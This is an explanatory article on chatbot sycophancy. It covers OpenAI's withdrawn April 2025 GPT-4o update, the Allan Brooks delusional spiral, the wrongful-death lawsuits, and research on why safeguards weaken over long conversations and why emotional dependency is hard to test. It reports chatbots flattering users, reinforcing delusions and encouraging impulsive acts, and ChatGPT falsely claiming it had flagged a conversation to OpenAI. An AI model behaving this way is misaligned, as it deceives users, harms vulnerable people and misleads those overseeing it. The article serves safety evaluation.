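OpenAI began releasing that update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It expected the changes to be subtle, so it didn't actively announce them. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

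Late on Sunday night, the staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with a user's messages, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

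### How user ratings may have encouraged flattery

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them in one model. Each of these had looked beneficial on its own, but the company suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

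A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each reply as

R = (1 − w) × P + w × F

where P is the score from the main reward signal, F is the score from user ratings, and w is the weight of those ratings. Take the earlier example of the woman who describes her plan for a café. An honest reply scores 0.9 on P and 0.4 on F, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on P and 0.9 on F. With w at zero, the honest reply wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

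Suppose engineers are considering two changes that each raise w by 0.2. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.70, and training begins to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its own, and real training has many more signals. But there too, testing each change separately may not reveal what the combination will do.

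In its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply when he read it, even if he followed the advice and regretted it a month later. The company planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with bad advice but may do less for emotional dependency, because a dependent user can stay satisfied for a long time.

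OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and nobody outside the company could repeat the training to check it. The company also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Good scores and doubtful testers

Each change had passed its own tests, but OpenAI also reviewed the combined model and could have caught the problem then. OpenAI reports that the offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The small group of users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new model.

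The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the engineers had just trained the model to improve those ratings. If people reward flattery in the training data, they will probably reward it in the test too. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The expert testers who tried the model by hand did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

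The update had good results, but some testers had a bad feeling about it. They had noticed something that the scores did not measure. OpenAI released the update anyway, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

The case for delaying the update is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. The company had a much stronger reason to wait if they seldom raised doubts than if they had doubts about nearly every new model, in which case it could have learned little from them.

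The review failed in several ways that need different remedies. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had not measured it by the time of release, which it could fix by writing a test. Its A/B test measured what users liked, so the company needed other signals, such as whether users later regretted acting on a reply. OpenAI also overruled a warning from testers, and another test would not have settled who could stop a launch when testers' judgment conflicted with the scores.

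### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and formally approve each model's behaviour before launch. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before general release. It would also announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

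Outsiders can confirm that the company introduced some of the new tests. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included sycophancy scores, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health that October. These scores don't show whether the company also introduced the alpha phase or redesigned its A/B tests.

The promise most relevant to the April decision was to block a launch based on testers' judgement even when the metrics are good. This promise is hard to verify because a company that heeds such a warning may release a different model a few weeks later, and the public never learns that anyone objected.

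### Should every rule have a test?

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. Critics argued that this alone should have led the company to test for it. They said a developer should test every behaviour in its specification that the model might plausibly get wrong, and think hard about faults the specification doesn't mention. Some wanted testers who sensed a problem to be able to stop a launch until someone had identified it.

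A basic test for flattery is not difficult to design. A tester could submit the same weak poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. Technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of such a test.

In its May post, OpenAI wrote, "Our evals won't catch everything." It said that it tests extensively for the severe dangers it knows about but can't predict every problem, and that real use helps reveal subtler ones, such as a change in tone. So its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from users.

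This is true of testing in general, as the critics accepted, but it is a weak defence of the April release because OpenAI had already discussed the problem and discouraged it in writing. The critics' rule would at least have produced a test, though a narrow one might have missed the problem in the update. A model might judge poems fairly and still encourage an angry user to send a letter he would regret.

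The rule would probably help less with harms that build up slowly, because the obvious way to test a specification is to check single replies or short exchanges.

### Allan Brooks and a million words

In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, Allan Brooks went through a delusional spiral with ChatGPT. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user's and the chatbot's messages reinforce a false belief. Brooks, who owned a small business in Canada, came to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. His case shows that restoring the earlier model had not removed the danger.

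*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the conversation. Steven Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher, and Brooks gave him permission to analyse the transcripts, which contain more than a million words. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws. It also treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

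Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation took 300 hours and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The spiral lasted about three weeks, so he spent roughly 14 hours a day on the conversation. The crowdworkers and conference visitors in the red-teaming exercises discussed earlier had less than an hour per task. Brooks got out of the spiral with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

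Adler ran some of the classifiers from OpenAI's work with MIT on the transcripts. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. They labelled more than 90 per cent as affirming that he was unique, for example by agreeing that he was a genius.

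These percentages come from one conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly, and they would be more informative alongside figures for ordinary chats. ChatGPT might also agree with nearly everything a user says when it helps with a spreadsheet, though it would have less reason to call the user a genius. The classifiers also make mistakes, as the judge models in the previous section did. Still, the labels fit what the transcripts contain, and the tools had existed for about two months when the spiral took place.

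Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The public evidence doesn't fully establish this. Futurism noted that the company seemed not to be using the classifiers, or at least had not said that it was. Adler did show that the classifiers repeatedly flagged the messages once somebody ran them.

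The classifiers can grade a conversation like Brooks's, but to use them for this in testing before release, a developer first has to produce such a conversation. If all its test conversations end after a few messages, even a good classifier will find very little.

ChatGPT's false claims about reporting conversations to OpenAI would have been easier to test. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do either. Adler had begun to wonder whether the company had added the feature since he left. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT could pass his messages to OpenAI's executives.

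Adler recommends that companies regularly test whether a chatbot describes its own abilities honestly. A test can begin with a single question, such as whether the chatbot can send a conversation to a human reviewer. A correct answer in a new chat wouldn't guarantee the same answer after hundreds of hours of conversation, but a wrong one would reveal the fault immediately.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. After he objected, the team sent a general message about hallucinations and encouraged him to give bad replies a thumbs-down. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging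 breaks in long sessions.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adler could read everything that Brooks and ChatGPT had written, but the full record is not public in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

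The family alleges that ChatGPT gradually became Adam's closest confidant. Their lawyer told PolitiFact that it "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". According to the lawsuit, Adam attempted suicide more than once while he was using ChatGPT. The family also alleges that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

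OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, reported by ThePrint, the company called the death a tragedy and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. In its public statement, OpenAI said the lawsuit quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal.

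The two accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and validate a dangerous thought in the next. A test that only checked whether the model pointed a suicidal user towards help could count many of those replies as successes. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell how the referrals related to the alleged encouragement, or how either affected him. OpenAI has acknowledged more generally that its safety features can degrade in longer chats.

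Seven more lawsuits, filed together in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, alleged that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's admission that testers had felt uneasy was about the April 2025 update, so it doesn't establish that anyone gave such warnings before the model's first release in May 2024.

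An order of the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) lists Raine among the cases that the court now handles together, after a hearing on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen. Coordination helps the court deal with shared legal questions and with discovery, in which the parties must hand over evidence. That evidence could reveal more about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o than the company has published.

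The court has to settle some basic questions before it can decide whether the testing was adequate. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes four. One is whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, and a court that agreed might reject the product liability claims without examining the model's design. The others are whether US free speech law protects a chatbot's output, whether the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts applies, and whether the usual test for a defective design suits a language model.

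By July 2026 there were about two dozen such lawsuits against OpenAI, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could reach 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. KQED's later report, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, described families still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

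## Why do safeguards that hold in short exchanges fail in long ones?

On the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), for example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI said this happens because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the conversation grows. It didn't say how long a conversation must be for this to happen, or how often it does.

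An ordinary chat leaves the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, so the training doesn't wear off. Each time the user sends a message, the product normally gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the model writes the next reply. Apart from chance, its three-hundredth reply differs from its first because it was given different text. Researchers have proposed several ways this text can weaken a safeguard, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

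### Length and content

Users usually say more troubling things late in a long conversation than at the start. This makes it hard to tell whether a model fails because of the conversation's length or because of what the user has said.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots with 50 fictional patients in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. GPT-5.2 played the patients and also judged whether a reply had crossed a boundary, for instance by promising that nothing could go wrong or by presenting the chatbot as the patient's only support. On average, the first such reply came after 9.21 exchanges when the patients followed a planned path, and after 4.64 when they looked for the chatbot's weaknesses and pressed on them. Most of the crowdworkers' conversations from 2022 would have ended too early to show these replies.

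But the planned conversation starts with harmless subjects. One patient spends the first six rounds talking about her café job and her roommate. The delay before the first bad reply is therefore partly due to the plan, as well as to any weakening of the model's safeguards.

Researchers can separate the effects of a conversation's length and content by sending the same message after different histories. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 models, using messages that invited the model to agree with something it should have questioned. Placing the message after 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversation about unrelated mathematics, science and coding problems made inappropriate agreement less common by 1.45 percentage points. Conversations with personal content made it more common by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even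 when they came from a different fictional person.

In that experiment, length alone did no harm. Studies of real conversations that went badly find more problems in longer ones, but in those conversations the content changes along with the length. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from such transcripts, found that several behaviours linked to delusion became more common when models were given more of the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 users' chats, found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Safeguards may weaken as these conversations go on, or people may talk longer to a chatbot that says it is sentient.

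### Training and testing on short exchanges

A model may handle long conversations badly because its developer trained and tested it mostly on short ones. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) report the criticism that developers often train and test models on isolated messages. A model that has learned to respond well to a suicidal message at the start of a chat may not have learned to do so 200 messages in, after acting as the user's closest friend.

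Public data can't easily fill this gap. Conversations in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chatbot queries, average only 2.5 turns per user, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025).

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial, since outsiders can't see what the large companies train on. *Pigeonholing* (2026), a study of models that get stuck on their earlier mistakes, provides some experimental support. The researchers placed artificial errors in the conversations they used for reinforcement learning. Models trained this way performed 43 to 60 per cent better than models given the same kind of training without the errors, including on unfamiliar types of task. Training on conversations that have already gone wrong can therefore help a model recover. The study doesn't show whether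 this also works when the user is suicidal or deluded.

### Adapting to the user's view of things

A chatbot is more useful if it accepts some of what the user tells it. If a man says his boiler is leaking, the chatbot shouldn't ask him to prove it. But accepting his word becomes dangerous when he says that his neighbours are sending him signals through the boiler.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) provides fairly direct evidence by comparing matched conversations in which a user became more and more distressed, either with or without a delusional belief. Without the delusion, every model failed less than 6 per cent of the time. With it, some models did much worse than others. Smaller open-source models largely stopped intervening where they otherwise would have. Their replies still sounded sympathetic, but no longer distinguished sympathy for the user's distress from agreement with his beliefs.

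The effect varied by stage. While the user's distress was mild, the delusion made the models, as a group, more likely to intervene, perhaps because a strange belief is itself a warning sign.

Repetition can also weaken a model's position even when no delusion is involved. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models became less committed to their first answer when a user kept raising other possibilities, and worse at recognising a correct suggestion. The researchers warn that a patient could talk such a model into confirming a wrong self-diagnosis.

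But some models become safer as a conversation continues. Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The messages came from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually developed psychotic beliefs about technology. Four trained psychology students rated whether each model recognised that he might be unwell.

Claude Opus 4.5 began to treat the man's experiences as a possible clinical problem on day 5, Claude Opus 4.1 abruptly on day 21, and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. The models that made this change didn't always give suitable advice. GPT-5.1 Instant made it on day 7 but never recommended that the man step away from the chatbot.

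Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have given somewhat different dates. But other researchers have found similar differences. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, compared models' replies at several points in a conversation with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. According to the news site 404 Media, these points were the first message, after 50 turns and after the full 116 turns, and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worst.

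In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a research assistant noted that GPT-4o had spiralled into reinforcing delusions within about ten turns. Another note described the second half of a GPT-5 conversation as consisting entirely of suggestions to seek help. A long conversation contains more evidence that the user is unwell, but also more of the user's own explanation, and models differ in which affects their replies more.

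### Drifting away from the assistant character

After post-training, a model normally behaves like a helpful, careful assistant, but it can still imitate other characters in the text it learned from. A long conversation might gradually draw it into a different role, such as the user's soulmate or prophet.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this change inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer of a model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded activations while the models answered questions as the ordinary assistant and while they played characters from a list of 275, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the assistant. The difference is a direction in the space of activations,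 which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant.

The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test stayed close to their usual state when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious, even though the simulated users weren't trying to jailbreak them.

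To find out whether this movement mattered, Lu and colleagues prevented it and replayed some of the conversations. Their method, activation capping, changes a layer's activations as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5.

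In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about him that he wasn't losing touch with reality. Given the same messages with capping, it answered more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised signs of serious distress. Capping also reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in response to jailbreaks that assign the model a character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

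The replays are good evidence that drift contributed to these failures, because the users' messages stayed the same. But they are a few case studies with simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most capable at the time.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, with little seeming to carry over from earlier replies. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model may drift over a long conversation mainly because the user's messages become more emotional. In one case, practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual state, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns.

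Something similar happens in much less emotional conversations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models personal questions after a long programming session. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might now name Python as its favourite language. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like behaviour, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

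The change often appeared at the earliest point the researchers measured, so it didn't always build up gradually. A short reminder of how an assistant should answer reversed it in nearly all the models they tried, although control messages suggested that the interruption itself may have caused much of the reversal. Liking Python is harmless, and the study doesn't show that these models would also have given a distressed user worse advice.

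The instructions at the start of a conversation may lose influence too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds. One hypothesis, which has not been established, is attention decay, in which the model gives the opening instructions less weight as more text follows them. This could weaken safety guidance that products put in the system prompt.

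### Memory carried from one chat to the next

A chatbot with a memory feature may store facts about the user and add them to what the model reads at the start of a new chat. A tester who sends the same opening message from an account with no stored facts is therefore giving the model different input.

Jain and colleagues studied 38 students at American colleges who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a participant's memory profile or conversations. The profile was associated with a 45 per cent increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent from GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the conversations, but the profile made no significant difference. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with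 either.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same tendency with fictional users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about unrelated problems separated the user's profile from the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no added context.

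There is good evidence that memory can make a model more agreeable, since two separate groups changed the information the model had about the user and compared its answers. How much harm this does over months of use is unclear. Both groups measured agreement in single replies, and the profiles of fictional people may be tidier than the information a real product stores.

### Consistency with earlier replies

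A model's input also includes its own past replies. If it has called the user a genius 40 times, another compliment fits the conversation better than sudden doubt.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy, using long tasks with answers that a program could check. The researchers edited the chat history to include more or fewer mistakes by the model. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

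*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a similar problem called "context pollution", in which errors and habits of style spread from a model's earlier replies into its later ones. In one example, a model wrote correct code only after the researchers removed its previous answer. The study also found that 36.4 per cent of turns in real conversations were largely self-contained, so the model might not have needed the history to answer them.

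These experiments show that a model's past mistakes can cause new ones, at least in practical tasks. Consistency can also protect a user, because a careful start can make later replies safer. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a model that told a deluded user early on that it was only an AI and referred him to professionals. It kept doing so as he got worse, and by the twelfth turn it was urging him to call the emergency services.

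### Measuring influence in delusional conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a chatbot's earlier replies matter in real delusional conversations. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of whom belonged to a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion.

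The researchers then estimated four kinds of influence: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages. For the chatbot, the model can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βᵤzᵤ + β꜀z꜀

where p is the probability that its next message endorses a delusion, and α sets the starting level. The quantity zᵤ is what remains of the influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z꜀ is the same for the chatbot's own. Each new delusional message increases the relevant z, which then fades exponentially. The coefficients βᵤ and β꜀ set the strength of each influence. A second equation does the same for the user's messages.

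The table gives Mehta and colleagues' estimates. The half-life is how long an influence takes to fade by half, counted in messages by whoever is being influenced. The last column is the average amount each influence added to the log-odds, the left side of the equation.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
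| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional replies had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but that effect lasted more than five times as long. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion again before the earlier effect had faded, the effects added up. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own past replies added more than 2 to the log-odds of a delusional reply. At the study's average starting level, adding 2 raises the chance of such a reply from about 7 per cent to about 36 per cent.

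A simpler version of the model, in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, fitted the data significantly worse. This counts against the view that users would have written the same things whatever the chatbot replied. But the analysis can only show that one kind of message helps to predict another, not that it causes it. If a user spends 200 messages discussing a cosmic mission he believes he has, the chatbot's replies will resemble one another partly because the subject stays the same, and the model may count some of that resemblance as the chatbot's influence on itself.

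All the participants had had severe experiences, and at least ten of them mostly used GPT-4o, so the numbers may not apply to other users or newer models. The labels were also imperfect, as a majority of human raters agreed with the classifier on 75 per cent of the chatbot messages it marked as delusional. An experiment that deliberately drew people into delusions would provide stronger evidence, but it would be unethical.

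Together with the experiments on edited histories, the study makes consistency one of the better-supported explanations. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after giving a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

### Three ways to test the same model

Anthropic has used such a test, and its results show that a safety score depends heavily on how the conversation begins. In a post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported how often two of its models responded appropriately in three tests on suicide and self-harm.

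| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenario | 56% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversation | 36% | 91% |

For the last test, Anthropic used prefilling, in which the model continues an existing conversation and treats the earlier replies as its own. Users had sent in these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button, and older Claude models had written the replies, some of which were poor.

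The two models differed by 1.4 percentage points on the single-message test, 30 points in the multi-turn scenarios and 55 in the prefilled conversations. If Anthropic had run only the single-message test, the models would have looked almost equally safe. Opus 4.1 was already the older model when Anthropic published these results, and both models have since had successors, so the scores are more useful as a lesson about testing than as a guide to Claude today.

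The 91 and 86 per cent results are not directly comparable because the tests use different conversations and standards, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 is better at rescuing a bad conversation than at conducting a good one. In the single-message test, the risk is obvious and the model only has to respond well once. In the multi-turn scenarios, it also has to ask suitable questions and offer help without being overbearing, so it can fail in more ways. The prefilled test measures only how well it recovers from an older model's replies.

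Anthropic ran all three without Claude's usual system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations, so the finished product may behave differently.

The results for sycophancy differed even more. In one test, a Claude model played a user for dozens of exchanges and another model graded the conversation. Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions (lower is better). But when Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, it corrected course appropriately only 10 per cent of the time.

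These results are compatible. The first test can't show much about a model's ability to recover if the model rarely starts flattering the simulated user. The 10 per cent figure also doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 flatters users in the other 90 per cent of ordinary chats, because Anthropic didn't choose these conversations for having bad replies, and some may have needed little correction.

Anthropic attributes Opus 4.5's low score partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Its smaller model, Haiku 4.5, corrected course 37 per cent of the time, but testers sometimes found its objections excessive. Anthropic had deliberately reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the simulated conversations would not have seen the downside of this choice.

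### How small failure rates add up

Even a model that passes nearly every test can be likely to fail somewhere in a long conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reply has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a safety rule. A test of single replies would give the model a score of about 99.9 per cent. By the same reasoning as for repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 300 independent replies is

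1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 per cent.

Now suppose that the conversation gradually weakens the safeguard, so that the failure rate rises evenly from 0.1 per cent on the first reply to 1 per cent on the last. The developer has to multiply the separate chances of success:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₃₀₀) ≈ 0.81

where p₁ is the failure rate for the first reply and p₃₀₀ the rate for the last. The chance of at least one failure is now about 81 per cent.

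A short test would hardly distinguish these two models. Over the first ten replies, the chance of a failure is about 1.0 per cent for the one with the constant rate and 1.1 per cent for the one that gets worse. A developer would need a very large number of ten-message conversations to detect the difference, but far fewer 300-message ones. Real failures aren't independent, since one bad reply can lead to another, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

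The calculation also depends on being able to identify which reply failed. For example, a woman might quarrel with her sister and tell a chatbot about it that evening. The chatbot says that she has a right to be hurt and could take a few days before she calls. She returns the next evening, still upset, and gets a similar answer. After 60 evenings of this, she and her sister no longer speak, even though each suggestion to take a little more time was sensible.

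A grader who judged the replies one by one could pass all 60. Every p in the formula would then be zero, making the calculated chance of failure zero too. A stricter rule for single replies wouldn't solve this, because it would also forbid good advice on the first evening. Allan Brooks's conversation contained plenty of replies that a grader could have marked as wrong, but a case like this one might contain none. The grader can catch it only by reading the whole conversation and judging the combined effect of the advice.

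## Why is emotional dependency hard to find by testing a model?

Testers can score what a model writes, but emotional dependency is a change in a person over weeks or months, and much of that change happens away from the chatbot. For example, a grader who read all 60 of a woman's conversations with a chatbot about her sister could notice that the chatbot kept recommending more distance, but might not learn that the sisters had stopped speaking.

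### Replies, attachment and loss

Researchers can look for dependency in a chatbot's replies, in what users say about the chatbot, or in users' lives. For example, a chatbot may invite attachment by telling a lonely man that it understands him better than his friends do. The man may express attachment by writing that he can't talk to anyone else. Later he may drift apart from a brother whose calls he no longer answers.

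A developer can grade a chatbot's replies before release without involving any users. Measuring whether users express attachment to the chatbot requires messages from real people. Showing that it harmed them requires following them long enough to see their lives change, and comparing them with similar people to find out whether the chatbot was the cause.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from emotional reliance partly by what the user loses, but the company's tests grade the model's replies. In its example of a good reply, a user says he would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT thanks him, says it is there to add to what people give him, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

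In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* (2025), a columnist whose partner works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic objected to that last question. It keeps the conversation going by inviting the user to say what he likes about the chatbot. But it might also help him understand what he finds difficult about people, so a grader could reasonably pass or fail the reply. Either way, the grade wouldn't show whether he called a friend the next day.

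Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in every 10,000 users lose touch with friends because of a chatbot: 10 because its replies encouraged it, and 20 because it was pleasant company at any hour. If the developer removed every encouraging reply, the model would get a perfect score on a test for such replies, but 20 in every 10,000 users would still lose touch with their friends.

Expressing attachment to a chatbot isn't proof of harm either. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, two chatbot companion services, had donated to research. They excluded transcripts that were purely role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to excessive reliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and separately for evidence of harm. They found at least one of the behaviours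 in 63.2 per cent of conversations, but evidence of harm in only 10.5 per cent.

Most of the harms were ones people express in a chat. Negative emotions came up 37 times, while harm to a user's wider social life came up once, as a divorce. Nguyen and colleagues also counted dependency itself as a harm, so the link between reliance and harm is partly built into their categories.

It can be hard to predict a reply's effect from its text alone. In one case, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, a reply most graders would approve of. She answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

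### What the transcript leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of them. No set-up detected the other two, which were users saying that they no longer needed to talk to other people and users returning to the chatbot compulsively. These two come closest to the usual meaning of dependency, but the annotators had found only six instances of them in total, too few to judge the set-ups fairly.

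People may seldom say that they have stopped needing their friends. Many of the chat histories were also too short to show a habit. Among the 63 participants with usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but half of the histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), several of whom are psychiatrists or other clinicians, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that even a complete transcript would not be enough. They point out that a user can lose sleep, withdraw from people or use a chatbot compulsively without ever receiving an overtly unsafe reply. They compare focusing on the chatbot's output to running an alcohol programme that only helps people who are already visibly jaundiced.

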